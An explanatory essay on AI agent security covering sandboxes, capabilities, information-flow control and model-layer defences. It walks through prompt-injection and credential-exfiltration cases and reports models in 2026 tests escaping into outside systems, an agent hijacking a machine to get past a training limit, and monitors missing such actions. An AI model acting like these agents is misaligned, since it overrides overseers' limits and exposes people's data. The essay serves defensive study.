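The idea of an external checkpoint is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's need to let people with different security clearances share one computer and write their own programs on it. Any of them might be hostile, so the computer had to protect secrets while running code its owner had no reason to trust.

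Anderson proposed to build on a concept called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. For the support assistant, the list might allow reading the sender's own orders and refunding the original card, and nothing else. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that does this job:

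- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Commercial systems of the time failed these requirements. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running on the user's behalf, so the check did not run on every access. The operating system could not reliably serve as the checkpoint itself, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it several times. In Anderson's view, even if they had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown.

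Anderson's design assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that the hardware works, and that other measures protect the building and the communication lines. The first assumption matters a great deal to the shop, because even a perfect rule that lets customers see only their own orders can't protect those orders from a fraudster who passes as the customer.

Pirch and colleagues apply the same scheme to agents. They treat the LLM as the untrusted user, the harness as the operating system's core, and tools as the requests that programs make to that core. They require protection to hold even when an attacker controls the model completely, because they think making LLMs resist manipulation is infeasible in the foreseeable future.

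Pirch and colleagues then examined four open-source agents, OpenClaw and three similar systems. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text processing may be able to switch off the file checks. This breaks Anderson's rule against tampering. One of the four, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, starts the whole agent inside a sandbox, which they think removes most of their worry about ways to bypass the checks.

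### Least privilege and complete mediation

By 1975 computer scientists had turned such lessons into general design principles. Two of them come up constantly in work on agents.

Least privilege means giving every program only the rights its job requires. The shop's assistant should hold a payment key that can refund past orders but cannot pay a new account. This limits the damage when something goes wrong and leaves fewer places to search afterward.

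Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Start-up is easy to forget. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let an attacker's project exploit this. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer.

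The principle is also a reason not to rely on an old decision after circumstances have changed. NVIDIA follows it in advising that a user's approval of an exception to the sandbox's rules should cover only one action. A developer might have a good reason to let an agent edit a start-up file once, but if the permission stayed in place, an attacker could use it a week later.

### The confinement problem

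Access checks don't control what a program does with data it is allowed to read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote. The program needs the data to do its work, and the problem is how to keep it from passing the data on to the program's owner.

Lampson saw that even when access control works perfectly, a program can harm its customer by doing its job badly or by leaking data. The customer can detect bad work from the wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The same is true for the shop, where a wrong refund appears in the accounts but a leaked customer address does not.

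He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

- **Storage channels.** The program writes something in a place that another program can read later. The assistant's saved notes are one example. Another comes from the cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes: agents in separate sandboxes found that they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software packages.
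- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides data in something that it has to produce anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, which its owner must receive.
- **Covert channels.** The program sends signals through effects that nobody intended to carry information. It might work the machine hard and then lightly, while another program measures the changes in speed.

Cutting the program off from everything else would close all of these, but Lampson considered that impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. A customer who can tolerate a small leak can instead limit a channel's capacity. For instance, a bill with a fixed format can carry only a few bits or tens of bits.

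By the same calculation, a 200-token free-text reply from an LLM application, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can carry up to 200 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 3,100 bits. That is about 390 bytes, enough for several postal addresses. If the assistant could only choose among eight prewritten replies, each reply would carry at most 3 bits. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner argued in a 1975 response to Lampson that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but can close covert ones only with an unreasonable loss. For a support assistant, the legitimate channel is probably the harder one to close, because customers want free-text replies.

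### What a sandbox is made of

Modern sandboxes usually combine several mechanisms. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the kernel, the core of an operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and the network, and programs request access to them through system calls.

| Mechanism | What it does | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filters and namespaces | Block some system calls, and show the program a reduced view of the machine | The host's kernel, which the program still uses |
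| gVisor | Answers the program's system calls from a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program | gVisor's kernel, with the host's kernel behind it |
| Virtual machine | Gives the program a whole operating system of its own | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines |
| WebAssembly | Runs code in a format that has no access to anything by default | The runtime, the program that executes the code |
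| File mounts | Make chosen folders visible, sometimes for reading only | The code that checks file paths, and the choice of folders |
| Egress proxy | Passes on network traffic only to listed addresses | The list, and the good behaviour of everything on it |
| Credentials kept outside | Add a password or key to a request after it has left the sandbox | The proxy that adds it |

Filters and namespaces are fast, and most containers use them. Their weakness is that containers share the host's kernel. The documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describes a program in such a container as "only one system call away from host compromise". A filter can limit which calls a program can make, but it must allow a broad and risky call if the application needs it to work.

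gVisor takes a different approach. When a program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks up the answer in its own table and the host's kernel is not involved. Some requests do need the host, and gVisor then makes its own call from a short permitted list. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit gVisor's kernel and the host's kernel together, and the two share no code.

NVIDIA prefers full virtual machines and regards gVisor's guarantees as potentially weaker. gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that ranking, arguing that the software that imitates hardware for a virtual machine can be more complicated than a system call, and that a bug in it carries the same risk. Neither supports its position with a count of escapes, so the disagreement is mostly a judgement about which code is less likely to contain a serious flaw. *Security Model* acknowledges that gVisor's sandbox offers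 little protection against attacks on the processor itself, and virtual machines have the same gap.

A normal program can reach whatever its user can, whereas a WebAssembly program begins with no access to the outside world and the host grants each capability explicitly, as WASI's *Security* explains. (WASI is the standard interface between WebAssembly programs and the machine.) This suits small jobs such as converting a file. Willison used WebAssembly to sandbox a compact version of Python and reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out. By Anderson's reasoning, this is encouraging but weak evidence, since a stronger model or a longer attempt might succeed.

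The proxy limits where data can go. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, it runs outside the sandbox and is the only way sandboxed programs can reach the internet. Anthropic notes in the product's documentation that the built-in version checks only the name of the site a program requests and doesn't decrypt the traffic. It therefore can't check what a program sends to an approved site.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox deals with part of that problem. Willison describes Deno Sandbox, in which code sees only a placeholder instead of a secret key. When the code sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. A stolen placeholder is therefore useless elsewhere. But code in the sandbox can still use the key while it runs, so this protects against theft more than misuse.

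### Filters are not boundaries

A simpler method is to inspect the model's proposed actions and block any that look dangerous. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a case where this failed. PandasAI, a data-analysis library, turned users' questions into Python code, checked the code for dangerous operations, and then ran it. The red team got past the checks and could run its own commands on the machine. The maintainers added a check by another LLM and released an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA thinks attackers can get past the LLM check too, and concludes that builders must enforce boundaries "structurally, not heuristically".

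Attackers can rewrite code to get past a filter, just as they can reword an injected prompt. A sandbox limits what the code can do, so it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Code with no network connection can't send data to an outside server, however well the instruction is disguised.

Inspection also misses any program that a command launches, because the harness can examine only the original command, before it starts. Operating-system controls apply to the launched program too. Willison came to the same conclusion in March 2026, after attackers' code got through one agent's list of safe commands. He distrusts such lists and would rather assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is permitted to do, then restrict the process.

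NVIDIA's guidance turns this into three mandatory controls for coding agents. The sandbox should block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the agent's working folder, and all writes to the agent's own configuration files. The last control matters because configuration files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can get another program to do what the sandbox forbids.

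### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its main products, depending on where the agent works and who is watching it.

The chat service claude.ai can write code and run it on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container with a file system that lasts for one session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the engineers worried mainly about protecting Anthropic's infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. They spent most of their review on the parts they had built around gVisor, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

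Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs access to files and commands to be useful. Anthropic first had it ask for permission before every write, command or network connection, and users soon stopped paying close attention to the requests. The company then added a sandbox built from the operating system's controls (Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux). The agent may read files and may write inside its working folder, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports similar limits in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI.

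One weakness of Claude Code's design is that a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The design then lacks the fixed-code checkpoint on which the argument depends.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a string of commands. Anthropic therefore gave it a full virtual machine and a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. The virtual machine can access only two folders on the computer, the one the user selects and a settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Passwords stay in the computer's protected store, and the virtual machine gets a temporary token with fewer rights. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the virtual machine's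 kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent took complete control inside the machine.

At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, which was the cleanest arrangement because no outside process could grant an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, the product stopped working. So Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside, a change it judges weakened security only slightly. It also moved out the local tool servers, small programs that connect the agent to things like databases, and left administrators to decide which to allow.

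Engineers disagree about whether the agent itself should run inside the sandbox. In November 2026 Willison released three sandbox servers that keep the agent outside and run its code inside. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire programming environment, including every helper program that the agent starts. Keeping the agent outside makes it easier to use and repair, and the virtual machine still confines the code, but each helper left outside needs its own checkpoint. That seems acceptable for a product with two or three reviewed helpers, and much less so for one whose users install new helpers every week.

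Anthropic's engineers report that the old, widely used components (the hypervisor, gVisor and the system-call filters) have held up so far, while the parts they wrote themselves had flaws, including a proxy that let files leave through an approved address. This is one company's account of its own products, but it fits Anderson's requirement that the checkpoint be small and thoroughly tested. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praised the account's unusual detail, having often complained that makers document their sandboxes too poorly for anyone to know how far to trust them.

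### Twenty-four times out of 25

In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise to test what happens when the dangerous instruction comes from the user. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and asked for help running it, and the employee ran it. The prompt looked like a list of routine setup tasks, but one of them told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of the team's 25 runs.

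Anthropic's model-layer defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The engineers add that a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too. They conclude that only the environment could have stopped the transfer, through a network rule that blocks it or a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

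The 24 successes all come from one prompt, which the researcher had written to succeed, so they don't give a general failure rate. They also don't prove that no model could have done better. A careful contractor might well ask why a setup script needs to send a password to a stranger, and developers could train a model to ask too. But one leak is enough to expose the credentials, and a model that asked nine times in ten would still send them the tenth time.

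Of the two environmental controls, limiting network access would have been easier than blocking file reads. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default because a coding agent often needs files from elsewhere on the machine, and NVIDIA makes network limits mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside the working folder. With those defaults, the agent could have read the credentials, and only the network rule would have kept it from sending them out. The rule would have stopped all 24 transfers, provided the attacker's address was not on the approved list.

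## The case for limiting authority and tracking data as well

A network rule stops an agent from sending data to unknown destinations, but not from misusing the ones it needs. Suppose a fraudster emails a shop to ask where their kettle (order A173) is. A hidden line in the email tells the shop's agent to refund order B204, which belongs to another customer, Jane, and to include her address in the reply. The agent can do both using only the systems that the sandbox already leaves open for its job.

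Many engineers therefore also want to limit both an agent's authority (what it may do with a resource it can reach) and where the data it reads may go. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, illustrates the need to limit authority with an agent that had legitimate access to a gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take.

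### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also saved statistics about how people used the programming language, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

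The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. Its code had been correct until the staff added the permission. Hardy explains that the obvious repairs failed because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden files would need a new entry for every new sensitive file. The staff then gave the compiler a way to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

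The support assistant has the same weakness. It has the shop's authority over every order but takes requests from people who have authority only over their own. If it outputs a call to refund B204, the payment service issues the refund because the key is valid.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. In the shop, the assistant would hold capabilities only for the sender's orders. The fraudster could still write "B204" in an email, but the refund tool would not accept that in place of a capability.

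### Authority that narrows

CoSAI wants builders to bind every action to a principal (the person on whose behalf the agent acts), an action, a resource and a condition. For the kettle email, the shop might grant this:

| Element | Grant |
|---|---|
| Principal | The customer whose verified account sent the email |
| Action | Refund |
| Resource | Order A173 |
| Condition | At most the £30 paid, to the original card, while the case is open |

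The assistant might pass the refund to a second agent. CoSAI requires the second agent's authority to be equal to or narrower than the first's. If A₀ is the set of actions the first agent may take, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets for the agents after it, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

and no agent in the chain can do more than the first one could. If a later system can't express the limit, the request should fail. A payment service whose keys mean only "may issue refunds" can't enforce "order A173 only", so the shop would have to put its own refund tool in front and keep the key there.

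Permissions also tend to outlast the work they were for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes PORTICO, a system that issues a temporary permission for each subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends. Another system in the survey, the Open Agent Passport, checks each tool call against a fixed policy before it runs. Under a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. The result assumes that nobody compromises the checking software.

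### Why a monitor cannot follow information exactly

Limits on authority do less when an agent needs to read something that it must not pass on. To decide about a refund, the assistant may need the shop's private notes on suspected fraud, which the customer must not learn about. A monitor could search each reply for text from the notes. But suppose the reply says only "Please send a photo of the damage". Whether that reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written if the notes had been different:

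| | Reply if the notes are clean | Reply if the notes mention fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | "Please send a photo" | "Please send a photo" |
| Assistant B | "We have refunded you" | "Please send a photo" |

A customer can infer from assistant B's request for a photo that the shop is suspicious, but can infer nothing from assistant A's. A monitor that watches a single run in which the notes mention fraud can't tell the assistants apart, because both give the same reply.

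Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a general result about this. It concerns mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy, which include reference monitors and firewalls. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy P only if P applies a test p to each run σ separately:

P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π

where Π is the set of all runs the program could produce. There are two further conditions. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later may make it acceptable, and every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. A refund ceiling meets all three conditions. A rule that replies must not depend on the fraud notes fails the first, because checking it means comparing runs.

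A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the shop's rule is met. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. This prevents the leak, but it also prevents the assistant from answering anyone whose notes it has read. Stricter rules can forbid harmless runs as well as harmful ones, and an extreme rule would allow nothing. So engineers who design ways to track an agent's data put much of their effort into reducing the harmless work their rules forbid.

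### Two rules of thumb

Some rules consider only which abilities an agent has. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to fetch private data and send it out. Willison doesn't think filters solve this. Vendors advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security.

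The ability to send is usually the easiest to restrict. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outbound requests that could carry private data but doesn't stop injected text from distorting an answer. Restrictions on sending can also leave gaps, as Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" show. The Claude chat service could open only web addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used the exception for links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Claude was allowed to open every link it followed, but its choice of links carried the information, much as assistant B's choice of reply does. Anthropic later removed the exception.

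Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers agents that change things. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Blockchain.News explains in *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* that an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for instance with a person approving its actions. The support assistant needs all three, so under this rule somebody would have to approve its refunds and replies, which would remove much of the reason for having it.

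The diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "safe", which is an overstatement. An agent that reads public product reviews and posts answers on a shop's website has no private data to leak, but an attacker could still make it post insults in the shop's name.

Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Anthropic's staff think coding agents are close to that point. In August 2026 the company published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such mode could recognise a malicious software package if installing it looked like an ordinary part of the job.

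### Deciding before reading

A less drastic approach lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls the order in which it uses them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The tradeoff is that the resulting agents can't do arbitrary tasks.

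| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get it to pick another action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
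| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a whole program, which can call quarantined models | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

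In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, the privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by variable name. It can have the software send a variable's contents to an address without reading them itself.

These designs have few drawbacks when the right actions don't depend on what the agent reads. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the boss can plan in advance to read the calendar and then send one email. The designs also work best with narrow tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if a plan allows only commands for finding and moving files, an injection could use them to put sensitive files on a public drive.

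Customer service is harder because the person making the request may be the attacker. Plan-then-execute protects the plan from data that the agent reads later, but not from a malicious request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead consider the action-selector and context-minimisation patterns for a furniture shop's chatbot. A shop that wants a more flexible assistant can treat its own standing instruction as the request and every customer's email as data.

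### CaMeL and the kettle email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. In a simplified version for the shop, the privileged model might write this program, in which "reader" is the quarantined model:

```
email = read_email()
topic = reader("What does the customer want?", email,
               one_of=["delivery", "refund", "other"])
order = latest_order(account_of(email.sender))

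if topic == "delivery":
    reply = reader("Draft an answer.", email, order)
    send(to=email.sender, body=reply)
elif topic == "refund":
    request_refund(order)
else:
    escalate(email)
```

The fraudster's email, with its hidden line about Jane, then goes through five steps.

1. **Planning.** The privileged model receives the shop's instruction and the list of tools, and writes the program. It never reads the email, so the hidden line can't add a step.
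2. **Sorting.** The quarantined model reads the whole email, including the hidden line. It has no tools, and the software accepts only one of three words from it. At worst it answers "refund" instead of "delivery", and the refund tool then applies its usual checks to order A173.
3. **Looking up the order.** The program takes the sender's identity from the mail system, not from the text of the message. It finds A173 and never asks for B204.
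4. **Drafting.** The quarantined model reads the email again, this time with the details of A173. It may try to obey the hidden line, but it doesn't have Jane's address and can't look it up. It could still make one up, or promise the fraudster a refund.
5. **Sending.** The software that runs the program has recorded where each value came from. The draft is based on the email and on A173, and the sender may see both, so the reply goes out. If a badly written program had included Jane's record in the draft, the software would have blocked the reply.

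Neither a refund for B204 nor Jane's address gets through, even though the hidden line may have corrupted the quarantined model's output twice. The drawback is that the program has to provide for every kind of request in advance. An email that fits neither of the first two topics goes to a person.

### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, and controls it with labels on the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both:

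{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy, which has two fundamental rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

Only staff may read the fraud notes, so only staff may read a reply written by a model that has read them. The check blocks both assistant B's reply and assistant A's harmless one. This is the stricter kind of rule that Schneider described.

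In a simple agent, one untrusted email causes the whole conversation to be labeled untrusted, and the agent can then take no consequential action. FIDES avoids some of this spread by hiding untrusted data in variables. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a hidden email and get a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether the email contains a meeting request. That answer carries one bit, too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planning model read it. The planning model can then pass the meeting's details to the calendar without reading them.

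FIDES does not guarantee complete secrecy. It tracks data that the agent copies into an output, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret data from the sequence of calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would effectively prevent an agent from using any tool with publicly visible results after using one that might read a secret.

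### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. They paired each ordinary task with every attack goal in the same environment, and used an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

An ordinary agent with no policy checks carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. A defence in which the model first discards the tools it doesn't need reduced this to 20. FIDES allowed 21 successful attacks without its policy checks and none with them.

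Testing against one standard attack would be weak evidence for a model-layer defence, because a cleverer attacker might do better. FIDES had zero successful attacks because of its policy check, so the result should hold against other attacks too, as long as the labels are right and the code has no exploitable bug. But the zero depends on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring found three against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues rejected after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, they did not count attacks that the policy allowed or attacks that only altered some text. A shop might still count altered text as a successful attack if a customer received it.

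The share of ordinary tasks completed, with no attack under way, was as follows:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. But the simple average completion rate across the four environments was 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES.

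Some of that loss comes from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES went from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16%. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behavior that injections exploit.

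The checks also don't ensure that an agent makes sensible decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It looked at amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The change passed the checks because the agent hadn't read the descriptions, and reading them would have made its decision untrusted.

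### Checking the program first

Schneider's result covers mechanisms that watch a program run, but not compilers, which examine the code beforehand and can reason about all its possible runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each action as a piece of code, which a compiler checks against the surrounding program. The code can call only the tools that the surrounding program makes available at that point. If any line fails the check, none of the code runs. For example, if one line deducts £50 from a balance and the next line fails the check, the balance stays unchanged.

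An additional, optional check limits which data the code may use and where that data may go. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks on the τ²-bench benchmark, about as many as an ordinary agent, so checking code in advance need not make an agent much less useful. That figure does not measure resistance to attack.

Other papers develop similar ideas. *PACE* (2026) bases an agent's permissions on where its data came from, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies capabilities to coding agents. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) turns each user request into a list of expected tool calls and permitted system calls, and checks every action against that list. It also uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy law, so this part of the check is not fixed code.

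### Somebody has to write the policy

All of these systems enforce whatever policy they are given. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with the author's mistakes. Mistakes are common. One study in the survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published on GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Such lists are especially hard to get right because the author has to think of every bad command. The shop's policy is easier to write because it can list four permitted tools and a few conditions for each.

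A general assistant with hundreds of tools needs far more rules, and they change with the task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one solution, in which a second LLM writes a policy for each request. If that LLM reads only the user's request, an attacker's email can't influence the policy. The LLM may still grant too much authority by mistake, and a user who has delegated a task to save time is unlikely to check the policy.

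Labels spreading is a bigger problem when an agent has a long memory. The support assistant's saved notes are untrusted, and so is any decision based on them. The shop can have a person approve such decisions, or it can relabel a note as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues mention the second option but warn that it can weaken the guarantee, because any injection the classifier misses is then treated as trusted text.

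Correct labels also don't protect the content of an answer. An attacker who can add an entry to somebody's calendar can't change who receives the day's schedule, but can change its contents. An attacker can likewise use an email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the text of every message to be trusted too, but then the agent could never pass on a summary of mail from outsiders.

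How much this matters depends on who reads the result. In the shop, the fraudster can corrupt only the reply to their own email, so the worst outcome is probably an embarrassing screenshot or a dispute over a refund the assistant promised. A doctor who relies on a summary of a referral letter faces a more serious risk, because a sentence in the letter could make the model misstate a dose. Rules about where data may go would not prevent this, since the letter has to influence the summary.

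## The case that the model itself must also be made reliable

Whether the doctor's summary gives the right dose depends on how well the model reads the referral letter. Many AI developers think agents need reliable models more broadly, because some harm will get past any boundary. They still want sandboxes and limits on authority, but they also count the model's own behaviour as a defence.

Proponents argue that the boundaries around a model are software, and software has flaws. A capable model can look for those flaws, and an agent that works for hours has many chances to find one. Even a perfect boundary must allow the access that the task needs, and the agent can misuse that access.

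OpenAI and Anthropic both made similar arguments after their models got into other organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI advises companies never to assume that any single control is fully robust. A control that works today may have a gap next month, because people keep changing the systems around it. In Anthropic's case, a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, but it still concludes that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. Any company that runs enough tests will probably misconfigure an environment.

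OpenAI also found that training can teach a model to work around its limits. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do that. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the reward it earned made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more common during one training run. In the later security tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.

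A stronger sandbox would not remove this tendency, so both companies are changing how they train models. Anthropic uses tasks that teach appropriate limits, including some in which a legitimate obstacle makes the job impossible and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. Anthropic left early versions of such tasks out of the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in its most serious incident, and now calls that a mistake.

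To measure their effect, it compared the released model with a version trained from the same midpoint on more of these tasks. It tested both for biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The exact figures are uncertain because another model did the scoring, in only 12 scenarios, but they suggest training can reduce the problem.

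### When failure rates multiply

Suppose the shop adds a second model to review the support assistant's refunds. The assistant proposes a wrong refund in 1 conversation in 100, and the reviewer misses 1 wrong refund in 100. If the two models fail independently, a wrong refund gets through in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of conversations, or 1 in 10,000. Making the assistant ten times more reliable would cut that rate tenfold, and so would making the reviewer ten times better. The same arithmetic applies to a model inside a sandbox. This is a good reason to keep training models even where the sandbox is strong.

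The formula that holds in every case is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where A is a wrong refund by the assistant, B is a miss by the reviewer, and P(B | A) is the chance of a miss given the mistakes the assistant actually makes. Suppose half of the wrong refunds come from customers' stories that are convincing enough to fool the reviewer every time as well. Then the rate is

0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

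or 1 in 200, which is fifty times as high. The shop would not discover this by testing the reviewer on a random set of bad refunds.

Anthropic found a real example when it replayed its incidents through a monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that the internet it had reached was a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. If the flags were independent, the monitor would catch at least one of ten such actions about 10% of the time with the reasoning and 99.9% without it. Both figures are probably too high, since actions in one session resemble each other, but the gap is still very large.

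Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. In another of the incidents, the monitor flagged the attack only because the model had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm; the tool calls and their results were not enough. A company could therefore run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that does not.

Two software boundaries can also fail together, for instance when an agent is skilled enough to find flaws in both, or when both depend on the same service. OpenAI is now putting separate network controls in the sandbox and in the cluster of machines around it, so that a breach of one does not also breach the other.

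### How much the model-layer defences achieve

After its incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. It uses ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark the models were working on during the incident. In those tests, the models had only light, general instructions and none of the usual safeguards, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. Using ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. In preliminary experiments, the harness and prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could also reduce it to less than 1%.

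That is a large effect for a change that requires no retraining. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If a model compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs before the change and 0.1% after it, 10,000 runs would still produce about ten compromises. The reduction may also be smaller for a company that builds its own harness.

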